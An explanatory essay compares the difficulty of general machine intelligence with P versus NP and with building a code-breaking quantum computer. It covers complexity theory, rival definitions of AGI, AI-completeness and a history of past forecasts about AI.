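# How hard is general machine intelligence compared with other open problems in computing?

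## What is being compared and what "hard" can mean

General machine intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report on how soon AGI might arrive, Davidson follows the usual dating of the AI field to a 1956 gathering at Dartmouth and says AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. Seventy years later, people often call AGI one of the hardest problems in computing, perhaps the hardest.

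Other problems have much the same reputation, though. Many regard the conjecture that P ≠ NP as the most fundamental problem in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. P versus NP is, roughly, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow goes further in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, he considers P versus NP the biggest open problem in all of mathematics. Physicists trying to build a quantum computer big enough to break modern encryption could fairly say that their task is hard too.

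To rank these against each other, one needs a scale that fits all of them, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

### Three kinds of open problem

P versus NP is an unsolved yes-or-no question with an exact mathematical statement. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for the answer since 2000. Mathematicians may take months to check a proposed proof line by line, but they already agree on what would count as a solution.

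Engineers know how to design a quantum computer but have not yet built one at the necessary size. The usual target is RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that is safe only as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Peter Shor published a quantum method for finding such factors in 1994, but the hardware to run it at this scale does not yet exist. It would need enough quantum bits that stay reliable for long enough, and estimates of how many is enough have changed. Specialists call a machine that could do this a cryptographically relevant quantum computer. Success would be easy to recognise here too, because anyone could multiply the two factors the machine returns and check that the product is the original number.

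AGI is a capability without an agreed specification. It has no formal statement like the one for P versus NP, and no calculation would settle whether it has been achieved. Researchers have no common threshold for it and disagree about how to measure progress towards it, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). The term once belonged to technical papers, but its meaning "has slipped" since then, Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Experts also have no generally accepted blueprint for building AGI. Companies train larger and better models and then find out what the models can do.

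"How hard is it?" means something slightly different for each problem. The difficulty of building the quantum computer is mostly a matter of years and money. Solving P versus NP depends on whether somebody has the right idea, which could happen next month or in a century. The difficulty of AGI depends heavily on what counts as achieving it.

The problems are also partly connected. If P equalled NP and somebody found a fast enough method, RSA-2048 could be broken without a quantum computer. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, says that a proof that P equals NP would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

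### P, NP and a seating plan

Suppose a host has sixty guests, three tables, and a list of pairs who refuse to sit at the same table. Each table is big enough for everybody. Can the host seat all the guests without putting any of those pairs together?

Checking a proposed plan is quick. The host goes down the list of feuds and looks for any pair at the same table. Sixty people make 1,770 pairs, so the host checks at most 1,770 pairs, and doubling the number of guests roughly quadruples the work. Complexity theorists call this kind of growth polynomial, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size (here, its square). NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve from scratch in polynomial time.

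With only two tables, the host's problem is in P. The host can start by seating any guest at table A. All of that guest's enemies must then sit at table B, all of their enemies must sit at A, and so on. If this chain ends before everyone is seated, the host starts again with someone who has no seat yet. Either everyone gets a seat, or some guest has enemies at both tables and no plan exists.

The method fails with three tables. Once the first guest sits at A, each of that guest's enemies can go to B or C, each choice leads to more choices, and the host may have to undo many of them. There are 3⁶⁰ possible plans, about 4 × 10²⁸, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need more than a trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods skip nearly all of those plans, and a laptop could seat this particular party without much trouble. But nobody has found a method that runs in polynomial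 time for every possible guest list, or proved that no such method exists.

The Clay Mathematics Institute explains P versus NP with a problem similar to the seating plan: choose 100 students out of 400 for a dormitory, avoiding every pair on the dean's list of incompatible students. There are more possible choices than atoms in the known universe. But the Institute adds that the problem may only seem hard because the programmer lacks ingenuity. P versus NP is more or less the question of whether that is true.

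The seating problem matters so much because of reductions. A reduction quickly turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another. For example, the puzzle of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match becomes a seating problem if each country becomes a guest, each shared border a feud and each colour a table. Any seating plan that works then gives a map colouring that works, so a quick method for seating guests would also be a quick method for colouring maps. If the conversion itself were slow, this wouldn't follow. Seating guests is therefore at least as hard as colouring maps. The direction is easy to get backwards, but this conversion alone doesn't show that colouring maps is as hard as seating guests, which could be much harder.

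A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Three-colouring a map is NP-complete, and so, by the conversion just given, is seating guests at three tables. Fortnow's examples include finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other and finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Tens of thousands of such problems reduce to each other, as he explains on Computational Complexity, so either all of them, including the seating problem, have fast methods and P equals NP, or none does and P does not equal NP.

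### Hard to run and hard to find

The seating plan is hard in one sense, and P versus NP is hard in quite another.

Complexity theory, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes it, studies the resources, such as time and memory, needed to solve computational problems. *Computational hardness* is how quickly the number of steps needed to solve an instance of a problem grows with the instance's size. *Research difficulty* is how much time, effort and money people need to solve an open problem.

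A problem can be hard in one sense and easy in the other. In an afternoon, a beginner could write a program that prints every possible way to seat *n* guests at three tables, but there are 3ⁿ seating plans, so no computer will ever finish printing them for a large party. Testing whether a number is prime is the opposite case. The number of steps grows only polynomially, but mathematicians didn't find a method they could prove was always correct and always that fast until 2002.

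P versus NP is a question about computational hardness, but its own difficulty is research difficulty. Computational hardness applies to problems with infinitely many instances of growing size, while P versus NP is a single question with a yes-or-no answer. Either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer immediately, but we don't know which.

Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists expect the answer to be "no". Proving that would require ruling out every quick method for the seating problem, including those nobody has thought of yet. The difficulty of such proofs has become a research subject of its own, called meta-complexity. According to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), researchers in the field worked on questions of this sort for decades before a series of recent results began to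 answer them.

Judgments of research difficulty can also change while the problem stays the same. In late November 2026, the week OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs about a mathematical problem related to P versus NP, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". About a week later, Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. He had already explained in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he thinks it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, though in the same post he admitted that he had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Both men know the field about as well as anyone does, but I wouldn't take either remark as a measurement of the problem's difficulty.

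Computational hardness is narrower than the everyday sense of "hard" because it concerns how quickly the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case. Many popular accounts state that NP-complete problems take exponential time, meaning that each addition to the input multiplies the work by some fixed factor, but nobody has proved this. The assumption is called the exponential time hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI published what it presented as a disproof, a method for 3-SAT (deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can come out true) that is faster than exponential and slower than polynomial. Cook (2026) treated the matter as settled in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* was more careful. It reported that a proof-checking program had verified a slightly weaker version of the result,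 still strong enough to refute the hypothesis, and that outside experts were organising their own review. Even if the result stands, P versus NP remains open. Fortnow expects that no version of the method will ever beat the software that people already use for such formulas.

Factoring a 617-digit number is, as far as anyone knows, computationally hard for ordinary computers. Shor's method factors numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, which leaves the research difficulty of building one. Computational hardness applies to AGI only if somebody first turns "behave as a person would" into a formal problem with instances and sizes, as some theorists have tried to do.

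All these problems can be compared by research difficulty, but the scale is rough because it combines measures that can disagree, such as time and money. P versus NP has been open for 55 years, but working on it has required little spending beyond salaries. A quantum computer or a frontier AI model requires expensive hardware before anyone learns whether the idea works. A ranking by years spent could easily differ from a ranking by money spent, and neither would be wrong.

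### Three bars for AGI

The missing specification matters more because the definitions in use differ considerably. Many of the best-known estimates use one of three definitions.

Davidson defines AGI as a program, or a collection of narrow programs working together, that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money than a human would cost. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of experts and of forecasters with strong track records, has the strictest wording about professional skill. Its definition requires AGI to be commercially available and to outperform the 90th-percentile professional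 in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Bar | Which tasks | How well | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Virtually any cognitive task | As well as any human | No more than a human would cost |
| AI Impacts (HLMI) | Every task, physical ones included | Better than human workers, without help | Less than human workers |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times the cost of human labour |

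If a system on general sale beat nine out of ten workers in every desk job, including law and accounting, but cost three times as much to run as the people it replaced, it would pass the Forecasting Research Institute's bar. It would fail Davidson's because of its cost, and HLMI both because of its cost and because it couldn't do physical work such as repairing a boiler. If a cheap system matched people at every cognitive task but its makers kept it inside their laboratory, it would pass Davidson's bar and fail the Forecasting Research Institute's, since nobody could buy it. A machine that met the HLMI bar would presumably meet the other two as well, provided that somebody sold it.

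These differences matter because extending a definition from desk work to all work adds the whole of robotics, and nobody knows how many years of research that would take. Definitions can vary even within a single survey. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the 90th-percentile definition in its main text, but a footnote on the same page uses a different standard, outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Its panellists forecast something else again, the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

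AGI is so loosely defined that people disagree about whether it already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. Others are unconvinced. Astra set the record on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle benchmark, but the foundation does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. When Elon Musk announced in November that superintelligence was here, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars and no robots to match an eight-year-old, NDTV reported.

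LeCun's examples are both physical, so they count heavily against HLMI but hardly at all against a standard that covers only non-physical work. Some of this disagreement is therefore about the definition rather than the machines.

Nobody can measure research difficulty directly, so people have relied on indirect evidence. They have asked whether general intelligence contains every other problem, checked how earlier estimates turned out, and looked for proofs that the goal is computationally out of reach. They have also considered what evolution needed to produce intelligence, how long comparable problems took, how much work remains on each problem, which open problems AI systems have already helped to solve, and when experts expect solutions.

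## Does general intelligence contain every other problem?

People who call AGI the hardest problem in computing often have a simple argument in mind. A machine that could do everything researchers do would also do their research, so whoever built one would get the answers to the other open problems too. For any open problem X, the argument runs like this:

1. A general system can do any intellectual work that human researchers can do.
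2. Human researchers could solve X, given enough time.
3. So a general system could solve X, given enough time.
4. So anyone who builds a general system also gets the solution to X.

The containment argument is that AGI could solve any problem human researchers could eventually solve. This follows almost directly from the definition of AGI, since research is a cognitive task. We can only guess whether researchers could eventually solve a given problem. They probably could solve most well-posed problems, but P versus NP might be independent of the usual axioms of mathematics, in which case no one could settle it from those axioms.

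The bigger problem is that the last line omits the words "given enough time". If building a general system takes time *B*, and running it until it solves X takes time *R*, the argument shows that X can be solved in at most *B* + *R*, but it puts no limit on *R*. A reduction is only useful if the conversion is quick, as it is from maps to guest lists. In the containment argument, the conversion is the general system's own research, and nobody knows how long that would take.

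Suppose, for illustration, that P versus NP needs another 20,000 years of one mathematician's work. A machine of human ability and speed would also need 20,000 years. A hundred mathematicians could finish in 200 years, and ten thousand copies of the machine in two, but only if the work divides neatly among them, and mathematics often doesn't. If the proof depends on a chain of ideas that would take one person fifty years to think through in order, more copies wouldn't reduce that time, but faster ones would.

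Davidson's definition allows a general system to cost as much as the person it replaces. At that price, *R* equals what the mathematicians would have charged, and *B* is an additional cost, so anyone who wanted only the proof would do better to hire the mathematicians. The containment argument therefore relies on the unstated assumption that the machine will be much cheaper or faster than people, or that its owners can run far more copies of it than there are mathematicians. That may well be true of software, but matching a person's ability doesn't guarantee it.

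So the argument doesn't show that AGI is harder than X. If *R* is enormous, X could stay open for centuries after the first general system, and would then look like the harder problem. A narrow method could also solve X before AGI exists, so *B* + *R* is only an upper bound on the difficulty of X, which may be far lower. General intelligence includes the ability to play chess, yet IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing else, beat the world champion in 1997.

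For RSA-2048, a system that met Davidson's purely cognitive bar might find a better design for a quantum computer, but somebody would still have to manufacture the chips and assemble the machine. *R* therefore includes the cost of hardware, which intelligence might reduce but couldn't eliminate.

### Problems as hard as intelligence itself

A problem is called *AI-complete* if solving it requires general intelligence, which means no narrow method could solve it first. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012) credits the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who proposed it in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 dissertation on computer daydreaming, where he wrote that anyone who could solve one AI problem could solve all the others. In 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gave two examples: seeing as well as a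 human, and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human. According to the entry, every attempt at these had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need, although both had looked like separate engineering problems.

The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", but showing that a problem is NP-complete requires a proof, while people usually call a task AI-complete based on an impression of its difficulty. The glossary on LessWrong, a discussion forum, defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution is equivalent to creating AGI, but adds that people mostly use the word to convey how hard something seems.

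The label also suits abilities such as vision and language better than single questions such as P versus NP. An ability applies to endless cases, so it makes sense to ask what else a machine that has it could do. Settling P versus NP might take general intelligence, but a computer that merely stored the proof would be no better at conversation.

### Putting people into the mathematics

Several researchers have tried to turn the impression into a definition. The only known standard for "general intelligence" is what people can do, so every definition had to include people somewhere in the mathematics.

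A captcha is a test that most people pass and current programs fail, such as reading a distorted word before opening an email account. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues wanted to prove that any program that beat such a test would also solve a hard AI problem, just as cryptographers prove that breaking a code would mean factoring a large number.

"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability for each instance and a rule for the correct answers. Some fraction of humanity must be able to answer correctly at a stated success rate. In reading distorted words, the instances are the images and the answers are the words. A program solves the problem if it reaches a chosen success rate, say 90%, within a chosen time, say a second per image. The problem is hard if no current program does this and "the AI community agrees it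 is hard" to find one that does.

That last clause makes hardness partly a matter of opinion, as von Ahn and colleagues admit when they ask readers not to inspect the definition "with a philosophical eye". They explain that they couldn't require a proof that no program passes the test, because if the brain is a kind of program, one already does. They therefore define hardness as research difficulty at a particular date. That difficulty can disappear when somebody has a good idea, as it did when a program that nobody considered a general intelligence cracked Gimpy, the distorted-word captcha that Yahoo used. *Up to the Challenge* reports that Jitendra Malik, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his student Greg Mori wrote the program.

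Von Ahn and colleagues compared hard AI problems with P versus NP and factoring as foundations for security. Such a foundation is good as long as the problem stays unsolved. They thought AI problems were a riskier choice than P ≠ NP, because many AI researchers expected machines to solve all of them eventually. But they suggested that AI problems might be safer than factoring, since somebody might build a quantum computer that could factor large numbers. So far factoring has been the safer choice, since software can now read distorted words very well and RSA-2048 has not been factored.

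In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) measured a problem's difficulty as a pair, with the human's work first and the machine's work second, each growing with the size of the problem. Their model, the human-assisted Turing machine, is an idealised computer that can request help from a person. According to *On the cost complexity of crowdsourcing*, the human effort in this model depends on how often the person gives input and how much.

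The Turing test is an example. A judge types to an unseen partner, and a machine passes if the judge takes it for a person. Suppose the judge types *n* sentences and the machine understands none of them. It sends each one to a human helper and copies back the reply. The helper answers *n* times and the machine copies about 2*n* sentences. Complexity theorists ignore constant factors, so the pair is (*n*, *n*).

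Now suppose the helper forgets everything between questions. The machine has to send the judge's whole side of the conversation every time, so it sends one sentence, then two, and so on up to *n*. That makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 sentences in total, or 210 when *n* is 20, and the pair becomes (*n*, *n*²). If the human's share includes the helper's reading time as well as the number of answers, it also grows as *n*², and the pair is (*n*², *n*²).

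Printed text in a single typeface is much easier. A person can name each letter shape once, and the machine can then read a whole library with no further help, so the amount of human work doesn't grow with the length of the text.

This gives a way to describe how much a known method still relies on people, but it ignores constant factors, which can hide large improvements. If a translation program needs help with every sentence, the human's work grows in proportion to *n*. If it needs help with one sentence in a hundred, the work still grows in proportion to *n*, so the measure records no progress even though the human does a hundredth of the work. *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) proposes a later model of the same general kind and uses it to compare well-known systems that combine people and computers. Counting human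 and machine work separately makes sense for such comparisons, but it doesn't indicate how many years of research it would take to do without the human helper, which is the main thing a measure of AGI's difficulty should capture.

Yampolskiy's definitions stay closest to the theory of NP-completeness. He imagines a "human oracle", a black box that can answer any question that at least one human can answer. An AI problem is one that the oracle can solve. It is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem can be converted into it the same way, whether or not people can solve it.

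His first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, because a judge can pose any problem that people can solve as a question, and the reply is the solution. He then reduces the Turing test to answering questions, and answering questions to understanding speech, since ordinary text-to-speech software can read a written question aloud. Chess doesn't qualify, because a starting position on a standard board holds too little information to encode every question a judge might ask. These conversions take so little work that they do bear on research difficulty. Someone who had built a machine that understood any spoken question would need only another afternoon to make it answer written ones.

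The proof is weakest at its first step. An ordinary person asked to calculate the orbit of a comet would naturally reply "no idea". A program could give the same reply and pass the test without calculating the orbit. The proof works only if the machine has to match the best answer that anyone alive could give, but a real judge would quickly spot a partner who knew everything. Yampolskiy also describes an oracle that gives the average human answer. Using that oracle restores the ordinary test, but it limits the class of AI problems to roughly what most people can do, which excludes advanced mathematics.

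Whether open problems count as AI problems depends on the definition. Nobody has settled P versus NP, so it counts only if the definition includes what people could solve with more time. Von Ahn and colleagues include whatever people could eventually solve, "even if we have to assume they will live hundreds of years". Yampolskiy had a similar difficulty classifying programming. He showed that it is AI-hard but couldn't call it AI-complete, because one possible assignment is "write a program that passes the Turing test", and he didn't know whether people could do that.

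### "The box was in the pen"

Yampolskiy lists machine translation among the problems that people have conjectured to be AI-complete. It's a good test of the label because the argument for calling translation AI-complete is unusually clear and older than the term.

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked how a machine could translate the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and most languages have a different word for each, so a translator has to choose. Any reader picks the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

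The usual answer at the time was to look at more of the surrounding text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped launch the field, argued that an ambiguous word's meaning becomes clear if one sees enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers. They already know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, which the story never states.

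His colleagues then suggested giving the machine the knowledge. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought hardly worth discussing, because people know too many things to write down. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine and so on without end, and works these facts out when needed. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do that under the same circumstances as a person. He also warned against what others had called the "80% fallacy", the belief that a program that does 80% of the job is nearly finished. The remaining 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent would always stay out of reach.

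Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among a growing minority who were quite certain that automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

Large language models now usually translate the pen in Little John's story as a playpen. They acquired a working knowledge of boxes and pens by learning to predict enormous quantities of text, without anyone writing them a universal encyclopedia. This is closer to Weaver's hope than to anything Bar-Hillel thought possible. Translation does need knowledge of the world, as Bar-Hillel argued, but he was wrong that machines had no way to get it.

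Whether this refutes the label depends on what "translation" means. A perfect translator would need something like general intelligence, and one can show this by reduction, using a story such as this: "Marie bet that 7,919 was a prime number. Paul bet that it wasn't. The winner smiled." French has one word for a male winner and another for a female one, so the best translation depends on whether 7,919 is prime. (It is, so Marie won.) The bet could be about almost any yes-or-no question, and a perfect translator would have to know the answer.

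But a human translator faced with a bet on an obscure point of chemistry would ask the author or default to the masculine form, and few customers would complain. In most texts, a translator can translate a question without answering it. Translation as people do it therefore doesn't contain every other intellectual task, and machines have achieved roughly this everyday kind. Courts and publishers still have people check machine translations where a mistake would have serious consequences, much as Bar-Hillel recommended.

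Translation systems became useful before general models did, which counts against the label. By the late 2010s, systems trained almost entirely on pairs of translated sentences were already useful for ordinary documents, and they could do nothing else. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was itself introduced in 2017 as a translation system. The label is still partly defensible, because general ability followed soon after, and the models that translate best also write programs and answer questions about law. But a narrow method had already got most of the way, and broader models then improved the part of translation that depends on knowledge of the world.

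That refutes the strict claim that solving translation requires solving general intelligence, at least for everyday documents. It leaves open the milder claim that the last few per cent of a task like this require so much knowledge that a system able to handle them will also be able to do many other things. Anyone who agrees with Jensen Huang that AGI has arrived could still hold that perfect translation requires it, but would have to explain how specialised systems got so far without it.

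### What a fast method for NP-complete problems would do for AI

Another open problem might also contain general intelligence. For example, the right kind of solution to P versus NP might also give us AGI.

In 1956, before the P versus NP problem had a name, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann asking how many steps a machine needs to decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof *n* symbols long. If the number grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², he thought, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. They could choose *n* so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the question further. Gödel's problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed formal proof quickly.

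Gödel asked specifically about methods that take on the order of *n* or *n*² steps. A proof that P equals NP might provide only a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps. For sixty guests, that is about 10¹⁷⁸, far more than trying every seating plan would take. The consequences for AI depend on a method that is fast in practice.

A fast method for NP-complete problems would turn machine learning into a search for the shortest program that fits the data. Suppose a programmer has 100,000 photographs, each labelled "cat" or "no cat", and wants a program that labels new ones. The programmer can check a candidate program by running it on all the photographs and comparing its answers with the labels, which is quick if the program is fast. Finding a small, fast program that gets every label right is therefore a problem in NP, and the method would find one whenever it existed. The programmer could then ask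 for smaller and smaller programs until no smaller one existed.

A short program that fits plenty of data will almost certainly work on new data from the same source, because there are so few short programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bits. If one of them mislabels more than 1% of photographs, its chance of getting 100,000 randomly chosen ones all right is less than 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Multiplying that by the number of programs shows that the chance of even one such bad program getting them all right is below one in 10¹³⁵. A realistic cat detector would need far more than 1,000 bits, and the number of photographs needed grows roughly in proportion to the program's length, but the same reasoning applies.

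Fortnow wrote in 2009 that if P equalled NP in this practical sense, near-perfect vision, language comprehension and translation would all become trivial. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1994 that anyone who could learn the smallest circuit that fits the data could also use that ability to factor large numbers, and so break codes that rely on factoring being hard.

Several items on Fortnow's list now exist and work well, though imperfectly, and none required P to equal NP. He later described how machine learning had delivered many of the benefits while leaving cryptography almost untouched. He also suspected that AGI "in the strong sense" would never come, even if P equalled NP. By "the strong sense" he meant true comprehension or consciousness, which is a different standard from doing people's cognitive work.

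A fast method might not be enough even for the ordinary bar. The method finds things that a computer can quickly check, but much intellectual work can't be checked that way. No program can verify that a novel is moving or that a peace treaty will hold. One could train a program to imitate human judges and then search for the novel it scores highest, but a search that powerful would probably find text that scores well because of the program's mistakes. The guarantee about short programs also covers only new cases that resemble the old ones. A system facing something unfamiliar might need to run an experiment, which fast searching can't replace.

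Even some well-defined tasks would stay out of reach. To play chess perfectly, White has to find a move that, whatever Black replies, leaves another move that works against every further reply, and so on until White wins. As the board grows, this is a harder kind of problem than those in NP, and a fast method for NP problems isn't known to solve it. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero can still play better than any human, because that doesn't require perfect play.

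Human beings also show that the link between general intelligence and solving NP-complete problems efficiently is weak. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson considers whether people can do this. One possibility he raises is that they are unusually quick at interesting special cases. A person sees at once that 301 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 300, while large classes of algorithms need exponentially many steps to prove it. But no known person can quickly find a seating plan for every possible guest list. Aaronson argues that even if computers couldn't imitate people efficiently, the reason would almost certainly have little to do with the kinds of hardness that complexity theorists usually study.

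He also notes that some pairs of computational problems are incomparable, meaning neither reduces to the other. AGI has no formal definition, so the idea applies only loosely, but it fits what is known. A general system might fail to settle P versus NP for centuries, and a fast method for NP-complete problems might not produce a general system. People are generally intelligent without such a method, so P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists expect to be true, would not prevent AGI.

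## Past estimates of the difficulty and how they turned out

People were estimating how hard it would be to build a thinking machine before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. Many of the dates they predicted have now passed, and the reasoning behind the estimates is often more informative than the dates.

### Turing's sixty programmers

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the Turing test. He expected that in about fifty years an average judge would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions.

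Turing based his prediction on an estimate of the work involved. He wrote that he would be surprised if the program needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage (125 megabytes), about half the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought engineers could supply that much storage and that machines were already fast enough, so the remaining problem was to write the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could finish in fifty years if they each worked about 333 days a year and discarded nothing. He found this rather slow, and suggested building a simpler machine, something like a child's mind, and teaching it.

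Programs passed a controlled version of Turing's test in 2025, after seventy-five years rather than the fifty he predicted. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, that is about 6.5 trillion digits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller program might have passed too, so his error may be smaller than that. The program acquired its numbers by learning from text, which is much closer to Turing's child machine than to having his sixty programmers write them by hand.

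Turing also gave a longer estimate for a harder test. In a 1952 BBC discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked him when a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred. Turing answered that it would take at least a hundred years.

### Twenty years, a generation, four centuries

Researchers became more optimistic once programs could do things that people find difficult. In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program that proved theorems in logic, some of them in new ways. Soon after, they wrote the General Problem Solver, which compared the current situation with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. The same procedure could be applied to many kinds of problem, so it looked like the beginning of a general method.

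*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* quotes Simon's claim that machines already thought, learned and created, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In the same talk, which he and Newell published in 1958, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

In his best-known forecast, Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This is close to the HLMI bar, since it includes physical work. The deadline passed in 1985 without such machines. In 1967, Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

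The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, collected these forecasts in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They blamed the failure on the difficulty of giving computers common sense. Minsky had hoped that cataloguing a few hundred thousand facts would be enough. Around 1970, his colleagues at MIT built programs for miniature worlds, such as a table of toy blocks, and hoped to expand and combine them until they covered the real world. The brothers argued that this failed because worlds such as business or the theatre only make sense to somebody who already has the common sense that everyone shares.

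Mycin, a 1970s program that advised doctors on blood infections, shows how far expert performance on one task was from general intelligence. In experiments, it was rated equal to the specialists, according to *Expert Systems and Common Sense*, a 1982 draft note by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". But Mycin had no concept of a doctor, a hospital or death. If a patient died after the recommended treatment, nobody could tell Mycin about the death and ask what to do for the next patient with the same symptoms.

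By 1982 Minsky had changed his mind. "The AI problem is one of the hardest science has ever undertaken", he told Gina Kolata, a reporter for *Science*. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, who quote the remark, write that his mood had changed completely in five years, but his optimistic book came out in 1967, fifteen years earlier. In another remark published in 1982, included in Todayinsci's *Marvin Minsky Quotations*, Minsky suggested that intelligence comes from perhaps a hundred different mechanisms and that it "might take four hundred years to unscramble the whole thing". That figure should not be read as a forecast. The new view was still around in 2000, when the computer scientist Mark Humphrys gave a talk called *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science*, describing AI as part of perhaps the hardest undertaking science will ever attempt.

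Minsky had also become more specific about what made the problem hard. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) argued that machines would have to do "ordinary, sensible things" before they could do wonders. He believed that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of what a genius has. If so, common sense is nearly all of the problem, and getting from there to genius is comparatively easy. Events since then fit this fairly well. Programs that could hold an ordinary conversation reached the public in late 2022, and four years later AI companies were publishing mathematical proofs produced by successors to those programs.

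McCarthy defended AI's slow progress by arguing that it took a hundred years to get from Mendel's work on heredity to the genetic code, so nobody should be dismayed that 25 years of AI research had not solved common sense. Taken literally, the comparison would mean AI could take until the mid-2050s. But he admitted that he included it only because the rest of his note was critical and he didn't want people to say that even McCarthy was giving up on AI. He could equally have chosen the seven years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the atomic bomb. A single analogy isn't enough to estimate how long such problems usually take, so we need base rates.

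McCarthy also thought that researchers might have to write common sense down as sentences of logic. Language models have since proved both him and Bar-Hillel wrong.

### Why calculus came before building blocks

Simon reasoned that a machine able to do what experts find hard would soon do the rest. In *Uncommon Sense*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky wrote that one program solved hard logic problems in 1956 and another solved college calculus problems in 1961, but robots that could see and move well enough to stack children's blocks didn't arrive until the 1970s.

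In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec also observed that computers can easily match adults at tasks such as draughts, but that it is very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. A calculus problem is a short line of symbols, and textbooks list the rules for changing them. A robot looking at a pile of blocks gets an array of brightness values. It has to work out which edges belong to blocks and which to shadows, then choose a grip and correct it when the block slips.

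Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has been improving animals' ability to see and move, so these skills feel effortless even though the machinery behind them is very complicated. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. People are bad at it because evolution has had little time to improve it, so it isn't necessarily difficult in itself.

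There is also a simpler explanation. Programmers in 1961 had to write down the rules, and nobody knows the rules for recognising a face.

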